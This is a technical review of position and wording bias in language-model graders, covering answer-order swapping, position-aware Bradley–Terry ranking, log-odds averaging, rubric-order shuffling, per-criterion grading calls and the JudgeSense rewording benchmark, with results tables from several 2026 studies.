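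For close pairs judged equally often in both orders, the multiplier is 1 / (1 − D²):

| D | First-slot picks between equal answers | Sensitivity left after averaging | Calls needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 99% | 1.01 times |
| 0.3 | 65% | 91% | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 1.3 times |
| 0.8 | 90% | 36% | 2.8 times |
| 0.95 | 97.5% | 10% | 10 times |

A grader that nearly always picks the first slot provides little information about the answers. A better formula applied later can restore the size of the grader's preference, but it can't recover the missing information.

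Position effects as large as 2.2 seem to occur. On SummEval, *BayesJudge* estimates them at about −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, where negative values mean a preference for the second slot. If these figures are on the same log-odds scale, averaging would make DeepSeek-V4-Flash lose almost none of its sensitivity, GPT-4o-mini 8% and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 68%.

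### Modelling position instead of averaging it away

OSCAR builds on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into a ranking. Bradley–Terry gives every system a score and sets the log-odds that one system beats another equal to the difference between their scores. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) multiplies that difference by a separate sensitivity for each grader. OSCAR also gives each grader a position effect and terms for answer length and for answers from the grader's own model family. It estimates all of these together, so the data must record which answer appeared in which position.

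Liu and colleagues tested the approach on 65,208 verdicts that Xu and colleagues had released. The main test used the In-House dataset, in which 18 graders compared 45 models on 990 questions. The researchers used 594 of the questions to estimate the models' scores and each grader's position effect, which they took from cases where the grader had seen the same two answers in both orders. They then held those values fixed and used another 198 questions to estimate each grader's sensitivity twice, first without the position effect and then with it. According to the formula, the first estimate divided by the second should be about 1 − D².

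The observed ratios closely matched the predictions. Across 15 graders, the logarithms of the observed and predicted ratios had a correlation of 0.99, and the observed ratios were on average 3% higher. For Llama-4-Scout, which has a D of −0.71, sensitivity was 0.36 without the position effect and 0.67 with it, a ratio of 0.53 compared with a predicted 0.49. The test left out the three graders with the strongest first-slot preference (D of 0.90 or more) because at least one of their two sensitivity estimates was zero.

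When the orders are balanced and the quality gaps are small, the two estimates have to differ by about 1 − D² whatever the verdicts are, because both are fitted to the same averages. The correlation therefore confirms that the approximation works for realistic gaps and orders, but it can't confirm that the higher sensitivities are the true ones.

Predictions on new questions are better evidence that the model should include the position effect. Liu and colleagues scored these predictions by log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual verdict. Lower is better, and always guessing one half would score 0.693.

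| Dataset | Graders | Log loss without position | Log loss with position | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-House | 18 | 0.623 | 0.482 | 23% |
| UltraFeedback | 20 | 0.609 | 0.505 | 17% |
| MT-Bench | 20 | 0.521 | 0.437 | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | 10 | 0.615 | 0.529 | 14% |

Adding length and model family clearly improved the predictions only on Chatbot Arena. But these are predictions of a grader's verdict when the order is known, which is where modelling position helps most. When the researchers used the systems' scores to predict human votes on MT-Bench, modelling position lowered the log loss by only about 1.5%, from 0.569 to 0.560.

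Including position in the model also moved GPT-4 above claude-v1 to the top of the MT-Bench ranking, so that all six systems stood in the same order as in a ranking from 1,689 human votes. Only two adjacent systems changed places, which is weak evidence of better rankings in general. The comparison was also with a model that ignored position altogether, and averaging verdicts over swapped orderings might have corrected the ranking too.

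One analysis does test the swap itself. On In-House, Liu and colleagues averaged the verdicts from matched pairs of orders and then estimated sensitivity from the averages. The loss was small for the median grader in this group, which kept 93% of the sensitivity it had when they modelled position. It was serious for a few, including Llama-4-Scout, which kept 54%, and gemma-3n-E4B, which kept 71%.

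Modelling position can also save calls, because not every pair has to run in both orders. Cai and colleagues work out which sets of comparisons are enough. Suppose a grader compares X with Y, Y with Z, and Z with X, and the first-named answer always comes first. The three log-odds are

(X − Y + β) + (Y − Z + β) + (Z − X + β) = 3β

where the letters stand for the answers' scores. The scores cancel around the loop and leave the position effect, although no pair ever changed places. Cai and colleagues also tried their method with five order-sensitive graders on human-preference data in which only 5% of the comparisons were in swapped order. Its predictions of human votes stayed about as good as with balanced orders, while those of a simpler model that ignored order became much worse.

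The saving depends on a grader's position effect being the same for every pair. If citations or some other feature of the answers changes that effect, as *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* suggests, a single β per grader will be wrong for some pairs, and judging those pairs in both orders is safer.

### When the loss matters

The loss matters most when a pipeline combines several graders and weights them by sensitivity. In Xu and colleagues' method, a less sensitive grader influences the ranking less. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) averages each grader's probabilities over the two orders, then treats the grader's fitted sensitivity as a sign of reliability. Under that procedure, a perceptive grader with a D of 0.8 looks the same on close pairs as an unbiased grader with about a third of its sensitivity.

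Someone who drops the least sensitive graders may then drop the wrong ones. Liu and colleagues listed the bottom three graders on each dataset with and without the position effect, and the list changed on three of the four datasets. On UltraFeedback, Mixtral-8x7B rose from 19th of 20 graders to 15th.

Cost may still be a reason to drop a heavily biased grader. At a D of 0.8, it needs nearly three times as many calls to settle a close pair, and a cheaper grader may do the same work. But this doesn't show that the grader is bad at recognising quality. Once a team has paid for both orders, weighting the grader by its shrunken sensitivity gives its verdicts too little influence.

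Thresholds cause a similar problem. A pipeline that accepts a winner only above 0.6 would reject the worked example at 0.546, although an unbiased grader would give it 0.622. In RLAIF, a soft label of 0.546 trains the reward model toward a gap of 0.18 between the two answers' scores, while the grader's underlying preference would justify a gap of 0.5. A reward model trained on such labels would understate the difference between close answers.

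Averaging doesn't change which of two answers a single grader prefers, so someone who only wants to know that can ignore the problem, apart from the extra calls. A ranking built from one grader's verdicts is mostly safe too. Cai and colleagues prove that averaged probabilities generally don't fit any set of Bradley–Terry scores exactly, but when either the position effect or the gaps between scores are small, the distortion is close to shrinking all the scores by the same factor, which doesn't change the ranking. When D is 0.1, the loss is about 1%, so it hardly matters for graders like the five recent language models that Lukassen and colleagues found almost unaffected by order.

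### Averaging log-odds

If the position effect adds to the log-odds, averaging the log-odds removes it exactly:

½ [(γx + β) + (γx − β)] = γx

In the worked example, the log-odds are 2.7 and −1.7. Their mean is 0.5, which converts back to the unbiased probability, 0.622. Each pair has its own two values, so β can also differ from pair to pair, which OSCAR doesn't allow.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) extend the method to longer lists of options in *AnyJev Technical Report*. AnyJev is a tool that has a language model choose from a fixed list by reading the probability the model gives each option's label. With K options, AnyJev uses K rotations of the list, so that every option appears once in each position, and averages each option's log probabilities. If each log probability is the sum of an option term and a position term, the position terms add the same amount to every option's average,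 and that amount cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

The researchers tried this with eleven models on two sorting tasks with 20 categories each, one for banking queries and one for newsgroup posts. They counted a flip when reversing the list of categories changed a model's choice.

| Task | Options | Flips before averaging | Flips after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking queries | 20 | 32.8% | 13.8% |
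| Newsgroup posts | 20 | 33.4% | 18.3% |
| Detecting prompt injections | 2 | 18.0% | 0% |

Accuracy on the two long tasks rose by 7.2 and 5.9 points. The value in the bottom row is zero because reversing a list of two gives the same two prompts, so the average can't change. Averaging plain probabilities would also have produced zero.

The flips that remain in the other rows show that position doesn't simply add to the log-odds. Rotation moves each option through every position but mostly keeps the same neighbours beside it, and reversal changes which of them come before it. Neighbours matter a good deal to these models. Zhang and colleagues blocked one model from comparing the options as it read them and gave every option the same starting position. Its accuracy on an 18-option task was then 4%, below the 6% or so expected from guessing, compared with 63% for the rotation average.

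A larger study of multiple-choice questions, *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026), had similar partial success. It multiplied each option's probabilities under an order and its reverse, which picks the same winner as averaging their logarithms. Over 41 models and 12 benchmarks, this reduced the number of questions on which the answer changed with the order by about a third. On some of the questions where the answer stopped changing, the model chose the same wrong option every time. Neither study tested graders, and a pairwise grader has only two orders to cover, so the remaining flips on long lists are more relevant to ranking many answers at once than to comparing two.

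The main difficulty for pairwise grading is that log-odds are very sensitive to probabilities near 0 or 1. Suppose a grader gives X a probability of 0.99 in one order and 0.10 in the other. Averaging the log-odds and converting back to a probability gives 0.77. If the first figure is 0.999 instead, the result rises to 0.91, while the ordinary mean rises only from 0.545 to 0.550. A plain verdict of "A" or "B" has no usable log-odds, since it amounts to a probability of 1 or 0. The method therefore needs accurate probabilities, which aren't always easy to get.

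### Reading probabilities from the first token

The usual shortcut is to compare the probabilities of the two verdict labels at the first token, the first word or piece of a word that the grader would generate. This avoids generating any text. It also returns a verdict even when the grader would have generated something else, such as the start of an explanation.

*The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) compared this shortcut with letting five small open models write out their answers. The prompt asked for exactly one character. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini nearly always complied, but on JudgeBench the three Qwen3 graders would have started with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs, depending on the model and the labels. Swapping the answers flipped the verdict on 89.7% of these 924 pairs when it was forced from the first token, and on 47.5%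 when the grader was allowed to finish writing. In all but two of the 829 flips under the forced reading, the grader chose the answer in the first slot both times.

So the shortcut exaggerates position bias, and a β or D estimated from it would be too large. The exaggeration barely shows in accuracy, which differed by less than one point between the two methods in seven of the ten combinations of model, benchmark and labels, because the graders were close to guessing on the affected pairs under both. The evidence comes almost entirely from Qwen3 models with at most 8 billion parameters, since the other two models left too few pairs to analyse.

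Even when a grader's first token is a proper verdict, it isn't always the grader's conclusion. In a sample of such pairs, Qwen3-4B went on to argue for the other answer in 5.5% of cases and Phi-3.5-mini in 5.4%, while Llama-3.1-8B never did.

A simple check is to add up the probabilities of all the allowed labels before comparing them. Zhang and colleagues do this in AnyJev and discard results where the total is below 0.99. For gpt-oss-20b the total was at first 0.000, although the answers looked plausible, because the prompt ended in the wrong place. The choice of labels also matters. When Villuri and colleagues changed them from X and Y to 1 and 2, the share of JudgeBench pairs on which Qwen3-8B began its answer with a verdict in both orders rose from 51% to 68%. Where the total is low, the grader can write out its answer for those pairs only. In Villuri and colleagues' tests, this required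 85.5% fewer written answers than generating one for every prompt.

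## Shuffling score levels and criteria in a rubric: a test with six graders

A grader that scores one answer at a time has no second answer to swap, but position bias could still affect it through the order of the lists in its prompt. A rubric usually lists score levels, each with a description of the answers that deserve it. When the grader judges several criteria in one call, the prompt lists those too.

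*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested the order of score levels and the order of criteria with about 2.1 million calls to six open-weight graders from the gpt-oss, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 families. (This is a different team from Xu, Tan and colleagues, whose verdicts the OSCAR analysis reused.) The paper's first version, from February 2026, shuffled only the score levels and used older graders, including GPT-4.1. It is still useful because some of its graders ran above temperature zero, where repeating a prompt gives more varied scores.

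### Choosing a score as a multiple-choice question

Each of these prompts contains an instruction, an answer to grade and descriptions of five scores, listed from "Score 1" to "Score 5". The grader writes feedback and then gives the score whose description fits best. This resembles answering a multiple-choice question, and language models often favour options in certain positions.

The usual ascending order hides this bias. Level 5 always comes last, so a grader that often picks the last line may have seen many good answers or may just favour the last position. Shuffling the lines makes it possible to tell these explanations apart. Each line keeps its number and description, so a 5 still means the same thing and the scores don't need converting.

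Five levels can stand in 120 different orders. Xu and colleagues used ten, made by rotating the ascending list and the descending list:

| Forward rotations | Reverse rotations |
|---|---|
| 1 2 3 4 5 | 5 4 3 2 1 |
| 2 3 4 5 1 | 4 3 2 1 5 |
| 3 4 5 1 2 | 3 2 1 5 4 |
| 4 5 1 2 3 | 2 1 5 4 3 |
| 5 1 2 3 4 | 1 5 4 3 2 |

Every level appears in every position exactly twice, so a position's effect cancels out in the average if it is the same for every level, as in AnyJev's rotations. The five forward rotations alone would achieve this, but level 4 comes directly before level 5 in four of them. The reverse rotations balance this by putting level 5 directly before level 4 just as often.

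### Bias by grader

All the graders in the first version favoured the first position. Qwen3-8B picked it in 30–39% of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with the 20% expected without bias. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120B came closer to an even spread.

The bias also depends on the score level. For every 5 a grader gave, the next table shows where the level 5 line stood in the rubric. "Reasoning" means the model worked through the problem at length before answering.

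| Grader | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30.3% | 30.4% | 12.7% | 8.8% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 26.3% | 24.7% | 16.5% | 12.4% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.3% | 33.1% | 11.8% | 10.1% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 19.4% | 26.3% | 17.2% | 15.3% | 21.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 24.0% | 26.8% | 15.5% | 12.0% | 21.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.4% | 28.0% | 16.7% | 11.5% | 25.3% |
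| gpt-oss-120B | 20.3% | 21.3% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 19.3% |

Qwen3-8B gave a 5 more than three times as often when the line for that score was second as when it was fourth. GPT-4.1 did so more than twice as often, while position made almost no difference for gpt-oss-120B. Reasoning reduced the effect in both Qwen3 models but didn't remove it.

Xu and colleagues compare this with an earlier finding that language models use material at the beginning and end of a long text better than material in the middle. The comparison fits only loosely, since the second position does as well as the first for several graders. This may be partly because moving level 5 also moves level 4, the closest alternative, so the table mixes the effects of both positions.

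An older paper, *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), found that the order of the score levels somewhat affected graders' scoring tendencies but left the overall distribution of scores much the same, again with the exception of Qwen3-8B.

A grader can also be nearly free of this bias without being especially good. On HANNA, a collection of short stories that people rated on six criteria such as coherence and engagement, the average of gpt-oss-120B's scores over the ten orders had a correlation of 0.393 with human ratings. GPT-4.1, with a much stronger bias, reached 0.464. (A correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise exactly in line with each other and 0 when they are unrelated.)

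### The order of the criteria

To test whether the order of the criteria affects scores, Xu and colleagues had graders score several criteria in one call, using HANNA's six and the four that SummEval uses for summaries. They then compared each criterion's average score across positions in the list.

A criterion's position in the rubric had a statistically significant effect on its scores in 58 of 60 tests, one for each combination of ten criteria and six graders. Scores shifted by up to 0.80 points on a five-point scale. For example, Qwen3.5-9B's engagement scores for stories were 0.52 points above their average when that criterion came first and 0.25 points below it when it came fourth. The pattern differed from grader to grader, so a correction measured on one grader can't be reused on another.

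One likely cause is that the grader writes its verdicts in sequence, with the earlier ones in its context when it writes the later ones. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) had GPT-4 score summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance in a single reply. The correlation between its coherence and consistency scores was 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human scores. When the researchers moved coherence later in the list, GPT-4's coherence scores agreed less with experts' scores. GPT-4 is an old model, but newer ones still write their replies in sequence.

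A shift in the average changes a ranking only if some scores move more than others. If engagement scores rise by half a point for every story, the stories keep the same ranking and the correlation with human ratings doesn't change. Even a uniform shift causes problems, though, when someone compares a score with a fixed pass mark, or compares scores from two rubrics that list criteria in different orders.

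This may explain why the order of criteria had a significant effect almost everywhere, while averaging over different orders improved agreement with people in only half the cases.

### Balanced, random and fixed orders at equal budget

Xu and colleagues gave each method ten calls per item and averaged the scores. The balanced method used the ten orders above, the random method used ten random orders, and the fixed method repeated a single order ten times. They compared the averages with human ratings on HANNA and SummEval, which makes 12 combinations of grader and dataset. (MT-Bench and another set of chatbot answers also appear in the study, but their reference scores came from GPT models and may contain the same bias.)

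The balanced method agreed with people better than the fixed method in 8 of the 12 combinations for score levels and in 6 of 12 for criteria. The gain for score levels was clear only with the graders that had the strongest position bias, as expected if averaging works by cancelling that bias.

Random orders did almost exactly as well as balanced ones, and the formula in the first section suggests why. For GPT-4.1 on HANNA, the spread of scores in the paper's first version implies a version effect with a variance of about 0.18. Averaging over ten random orders cuts that to 0.018, a typical error of about 0.14 points on a five-point scale. A perfectly balanced design could at best remove that error, which is small compared with the grader's other disagreements with people. Someone setting up a grading pipeline can therefore shuffle the list at random without constructing a balanced set.

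The researchers also measured how much of the ten-order gain they could get with fewer calls. If averaging k orders divides the version effect's variance by k, then k orders should give this share of what ten orders give:

(1 − 1/k) / (1 − 1/10)

This assumes that small reductions in error raise the correlation in proportion. The measured shares for score levels come close to it:

| Method | Calls | Share of the gain, measured | Share expected |
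|---|---|---|---|
| One order, read once | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Three orders | 3 | 70% | 74% |
| Five orders | 5 | 87% | 89% |
| Ten orders | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| One order, read ten times | 10 | 8% | depends on the noise |

So the gain levels off about as fast as it would if the errors were independent. Three orders look like a sensible default, since the second and third calls add 17 percentage points and the next five add only 13.

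### How much of the gain comes from averaging out noise

The 8% for repeated prompts is weaker evidence than it seems that changing the order is what helps, because these runs used temperature zero. Repeats barely vary at that setting, so the fixed method does little to test whether ordinary noise reduction could have produced a similar gain.

Graders don't always give the same score to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran seven graders twice on identical prompts at that setting. On SummEval, Gemma-4-31B gave the same score 97.7% of the time and gpt-oss-120B 78.2%. Across five benchmarks, the rates ranged from 64.3% to 97.7%. Averaging repeated runs can therefore help some graders even at temperature zero.

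The first version of Xu and colleagues' paper allows a better test, because the two Qwen3 models ran at a temperature of 0.3 when they reasoned. By the formula, repeating a prompt should recover a share of the gain equal to the noise's share of the total variance:

σ² / (τ² + σ²)

The spread of an answer's ten scores under one order estimates σ², and the spread over ten different orders estimates τ² + σ². The next table shows these spreads alongside the correlations with human ratings, averaged over HANNA and SummEval.

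| Grader | Temperature | Noise's share of variance | One reading | Ten repeats | Ten orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 3% | 0.344 | 0.349 | 0.400 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 3% | 0.369 | 0.383 | 0.360 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 18% | 0.412 | 0.431 | 0.462 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 30% | 0.400 | 0.424 | 0.445 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0 | 46% | 0.373 | 0.393 | 0.401 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 0.3 | 74% | 0.342 | 0.382 | 0.409 |
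| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 0.3 | 84% | 0.264 | 0.342 | 0.381 |

Ten repeats produced about two thirds as much improvement as ten orders for the two graders at temperature 0.3, but less than a tenth as much for Qwen3-32B without reasoning. The 8% figure therefore applies to graders with very little noise and shouldn't be used for a grader that samples its words at random.

The same rows also support the paper's main claim. Both reasoning graders did better with ten orders than with ten repeats on both datasets, even though the repeats varied enough for averaging to remove a good deal of noise.

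### When the usual order is already a good one

Qwen3-8B is the only grader in the table whose agreement with people fell with averaging over ten orders. The ascending order happened to be the best of the ten for this grader on both datasets. On HANNA, the average over ten orders (0.332) was better than a typical single order (0.295) but worse than ten repeats of the ascending order (0.378).

For Qwen3-32B with reasoning, the ascending order was the worst of the ten on HANNA. A single reading in that order had a correlation of 0.205 with human ratings, compared with 0.279 for the average order. A comparison with one fixed order therefore reflects both the benefit of averaging and how good or bad that order happens to be. Over all seven setups, the ascending order was about average. A single reading had an average correlation of 0.357 in ascending order and 0.356 over all ten orders.

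Kim and colleagues found the same problem when they changed the rubric in a different way. They kept the criteria but reversed the scale, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant very poor, then converted the scores back. Reversing the scale changed more scores than a plain rerun did in 34 of 35 combinations of grader and benchmark. Averaging one normal and one reversed score looked useful compared with a single call, raising accuracy in 17 of 21 combinations on benchmarks that compare two answers.

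The result was much weaker when the methods used the same number of calls. The researchers compared the mixed pair with two normal calls and with two reversed calls, using four graders and five benchmarks. The mixed pair did not clearly beat both alternatives in any of the 20 combinations of grader and benchmark. On RewardBench, a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers, Gemma-4-31B gained 2.8 percentage points from the mixed pair over two normal calls but only 0.2 over two reversed calls, so the reversed scale alone would have given nearly all of the improvement.

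This doesn't refute the result for shuffled levels, because averaging over two versions evens out less than averaging over ten, and reversing a scale is a different change from shuffling its levels. But it suggests that Xu and colleagues' comparison would be more convincing with several fixed orders, each repeated ten times.

If some orders are better than others, a cheaper approach is to find a good one and use it for every item. Xu and colleagues suggest choosing it without human labels. For each level in a candidate order, they look up how often the grader gave that score when the level stood in that place, as a share of all the times it gave that score. They then add up the distances from 20%:

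bias cost = |share for the level in 1st place − 20%| + … + |share for the level in 5th place − 20%|

For GPT-4.1, the ascending order had a bias cost of 13.6 points and the descending order 5.8. The descending order also agreed better with people, ranking 3rd of the ten orders on average, while the ascending order ranked 7th. Across the seven setups, the order with the lowest bias cost ranked in the top half for agreement six times, compared with four times for the ascending order. The exception was Qwen3-32B without reasoning, where the order with the lowest bias cost ranked 9th and the ascending order 6th. Seven cases are too few to rely on, but the method needs extra calls only on a trial set.

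Xu and colleagues also tried to correct the bias through the wording of the prompt, and concluded that such fixes fail. When they raised the reasoning effort of the gpt-oss models, the bias went up at some settings and down at others, and agreement with people didn't consistently improve.

### Changes in the best answer

Xu and colleagues also found that, on 15–41% of prompts, replacing the fixed order with balanced ones changed which of several answers scored highest. This matters for picking the best of several answers and for training, where using more orders multiplies the number of calls.

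The range probably overstates the effect of position bias, because whole-number scores often tie. Suppose a grader gives two good answers a 4 on all ten repeats. Over ten different orders, their averages might be 4.2 and 3.9, so one would win. If the fixed method broke the tie by taking the answer listed first, the winner would change about half the time, even though the two answers' fixed scores were equal. Xu and colleagues don't discuss ties, so we can't tell how many of the changes they caused.

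These figures also lack a repeat baseline. At temperature zero, noise alone would probably change few winners for the steadier graders, but it could change many for gpt-oss-120B, whose verdicts were often inconsistent in Kim and colleagues' test. A changed winner also isn't necessarily a better one. Only the correlations with human ratings give evidence of whether the verdicts improved, and those correlations rose in some combinations but not in others.

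### One call per criterion

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) present *Autorubric*, a software framework that by default grades each criterion in a separate call, so the order of criteria can't matter. With N graders and M criteria, it makes N × M calls, each returning one verdict and a short explanation. The main reason they give is that graders who judge several qualities together tend to blend them. Psychologists call this the halo effect and have documented it in human raters since 1920.

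Grading each criterion in a separate call doesn't change the order of the score levels, because each call still lists them. Autorubric shuffles the levels at random and gives each a fixed value, so a level counts the same wherever it is listed. By default, however, it grades each criterion only once, in one random order, so individual verdicts stay biased, as they do when a grader judges each pair of answers once in random order.

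Rao and Callison-Burch turned off the shuffling for 80 chatbot conversations with six criteria each. Exact agreement with the reference labels barely changed for Gemini 3 Flash, from 60.4% to 60.0%. It fell from 51.0% to 46.7% for GPT-5.4-nano and rose from 19.4% to 24.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, which was no better than chance at this task. They ran each setup only once, so some of these differences may be noise.

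In a later paper, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) measured how separate calls for each criterion affect cost and results. Three inexpensive graders judged 1,021 texts from nine datasets, which included chemistry answers, medical advice and learners' essays. The rubrics averaged 4.9 criteria, and the graders judged the texts once with a call for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in a single call.

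| Grader | Cost of separate calls, relative to one call | Verdicts that differed between methods | Verdicts that changed on a rerun | Accuracy of one call minus separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.82 times | 24.3% | 13.8% | +1.5 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.79 times | 11.6% | 7.4% | +1.4 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.23 times | 22.6% | 12.1% | +0.3 points |

The cost rises far less than the number of calls because most of the money pays for the text a grader generates, and the grader has to reason about every criterion under either method. Providers also charge less for an opening that many prompts share, which lowered the cost for two of the three graders. The discount rarely covered the text being graded because these prompts put the criterion before it. Putting the text being graded first might lower the cost further.

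The choice of method affects verdicts. On the tenth of the texts that were rerun, the two methods disagreed more often than two identical runs did, by 9.5 percentage points for Luna, 3.5 for Gemini and 10.3 for DeepSeek. Some of that difference may reflect changes at the providers, since the two sets of runs were eight days apart.

But separate calls did not make the graders more accurate overall. The small advantage of a single call for Luna and Gemini came from the learners' essays, where it gained about 6 points. Without the essays, separate calls were ahead by 0.5 points for Luna and 0.7 for Gemini, and a single call was ahead by 1.2 for DeepSeek. All three differences could be due to chance. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tested graders on tasks involving images, likewise found that putting all the criteria in one call affected models unevenly. Seeing the other criteria may sometimes help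 a grader understand what each one should cover, which would offset some of the harm from blending them.

For a rubric with several criteria, a separate call for each criterion is still the cheaper way to deal with criterion order. Separate calls remove the order effect for 1.2 to 1.8 times the cost of one call for the whole rubric, and for no more than about 2.5 times on the dataset with ten criteria per text. Running the whole rubric in three shuffled orders costs about three times as much as one, before any discount, and only reduces the effect. If the score levels also need shuffling, three orders for each separate call would bring the total to between four and six times the cost of a single call for the whole rubric. A team on a tight budget could shuffle the levels only for criteria that have several, and ask for a yes or no on the rest.

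## How much rewording alone changes verdicts: the JudgeSense benchmark

Swapping answers and shuffling rubrics change only the order of a prompt's words. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measures how often rewording alone changes the verdicts of 25 graders on four tasks, which helps in deciding whether to average over paraphrases.

### Subtracting the repeat baseline

Counting every verdict that changes between two wordings would overstate the effect of wording, because noise alone changes some of them. JudgeSense therefore subtracts a repeat baseline, as Lukassen and colleagues do for swapped answers. It sends every item to the grader four times, twice under each of two wordings, and computes

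loss = agreement between repeats − agreement between wordings

When Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the coherence of summaries, it gave the same score on 99.8% of repeats and 79.2% of rewordings, a loss of 20.6 percentage points. The paper calls this loss ΔJSS and reports it with a minus sign.

The loss has a simple form. Suppose the grader gives verdict k with probability pₖ under the first wording and qₖ under the second. Two calls with different wordings agree with probability Σ pₖqₖ, and two calls with the same wording agree with probability Σ pₖ² or Σ qₖ². Averaging those last two and subtracting the first gives

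loss = ½ Σ (pₖ − qₖ)²

A square can't be negative, so any difference between the two sets of probabilities produces a loss. Almost no grader will treat two wordings exactly alike, so a statistically significant loss is unsurprising, and the important result is its size.

### Tasks and wordings

The 880 items come from datasets that people had already labelled.

| Task | Items | Source | What the grader returns |
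|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 250 | TruthfulQA, questions that invite common misconceptions | Yes or no |
| Coherence | 250 | SummEval summaries | A score from 1 to 5 |
| Relevance | 250 | TREC-COVID, searches of medical papers | The more relevant of two passages |
| Preference | 130 | MT-Bench answers with human votes | The better of two answers |

Each task has five wordings, and each item uses two of them. One factuality pair is "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." The relevance and preference items appear with their options in both orders, so a grader that always answers A scores no better than chance.

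All but one of the graders ran at temperature zero, and the researchers turned off reasoning where they could. The results therefore describe graders that answer immediately from a one-line instruction. An automatic check confirmed that both wordings in a pair allow the same answers and that neither reverses the question. But no person or model checked whether the wordings call for the same judgement. If some don't, part of the loss comes from graders reasonably answering a different question.

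### Losses on the four tasks

| Task | Graders | Average loss | p-value for a loss above 2 points | Passes the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 19 | 18.1 points | 0.0008 | Yes |
| Factuality | 24 | 5.7 points | 0.0076 | Yes |
| Preference | 20 | 4.5 points | 0.0416 | No |
| Relevance | 24 | 3.4 points | 0.1055 | No |

Bellibatlu and colleagues treat a loss below 2 points as too small to matter in practice, a threshold they set after seeing the first grader's results. All four tasks pass it if every grader counts as independent evidence. But Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B come from one company and probably share much of their training data and methods. If one is sensitive to a particular wording, the others are likely to be too, so their three results are weaker evidence than results from three different companies' models.

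The researchers therefore grouped graders by the company that trained them, which leaves six to eight groups per task. The average losses stay the same, but their uncertainty is 1.4 to 1.6 times as large. If preference were the only task, it would still pass, since its p-value of 0.0416 is below the usual 0.05. But testing four tasks makes a false positive more likely, and the standard correction lowers the limit for preference to 0.025, which it misses. Relevance misses by more. The best estimate for both tasks is still above 2 points, so the result leaves open whether the losses are negligible. With a threshold of 5 points, only coherence would pass.

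Much of the gap between coherence and the other tasks comes from coherence's five-point scale, which gives a rewording more chances to change the verdict than a two-way choice does. Merging 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low" cut the coherence loss from 18.1 points to 7.4. That is still the largest loss of the four tasks, but only about 1.3 times the loss on factuality. Most changes on the full scale were by a single point. Yes-or-no verdicts can also hide the effect of a rewording. At temperature zero, a grader that gives "yes" a probability of 95% under one wording and 60% under another will answer "yes" both times.

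### Older, newer and noisier graders

Graders differed most on coherence, where these six cover the full range:

| Grader | Loss on coherence |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.2 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.2 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.6 points |
| Magistral Small | 12.4 points |
| Mistral Medium | 8.6 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.2 points |

Newer graders were often steadier. Of the sixteen graders with usable results on all four tasks, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the smallest average loss, and the two newest Qwen models ranked fourth and fifth. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama-3.1-8B ranked near the bottom. The exception is Llama 4 Scout, which had the largest average loss despite being newer than Llama-3.1-8B. Size did not predict steadiness within the Qwen3 family, whose 8B, 14B and 32B models lost 6.0, 4.2 and 4.4 points on factuality and 3.2, 0.4 and 3.6 on relevance. The study includes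 no OpenAI models.

A small loss can also come from a noisy grader. For example, if a grader says "yes" to an item 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under the other, its verdicts agree 48% of the time between wordings and 52% of the time between repeats of the same wording, so the loss is only 4 points. That figure correctly reflects how little the wording adds to the disagreement, but the grader's verdicts are nearly random. At temperature zero, the grader would always say "yes" to one wording and "no" to the other, and the loss on that item would be 100 points.

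Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a milder version of this when run inside an agent harness, software that manages a model's work on longer tasks. The harness sent items in batches of fifty and gave no control over temperature. On coherence, agreement between wordings dropped from 79.2% to 56.0%, but agreement between repeats dropped further, from 99.8% to 68.4%, so the measured loss shrank from 20.6 points to 12.4 even though the grader had become much less consistent.

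For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret a loss when repeats agree less than 90% of the time, which excludes 11 of their 98 combinations of grader and task. Gemini 3.7 Flash barely qualifies on coherence, at 90.2%, so noise may partly explain its first place there.

### The withdrawn first version

The researchers withdrew an earlier version of JudgeSense after reviewers found serious defects. In that version, eight of the nine graders tested appeared to change their factuality verdicts on about 37% of items, because one wording asked whether a response contained errors, so "no" meant the response was accurate. A grader that answered both wordings correctly said "yes" to one and "no" to the other, and the benchmark counted this as a change. After the researchers converted the answers to a common meaning, those eight graders gave consistent verdicts every time.

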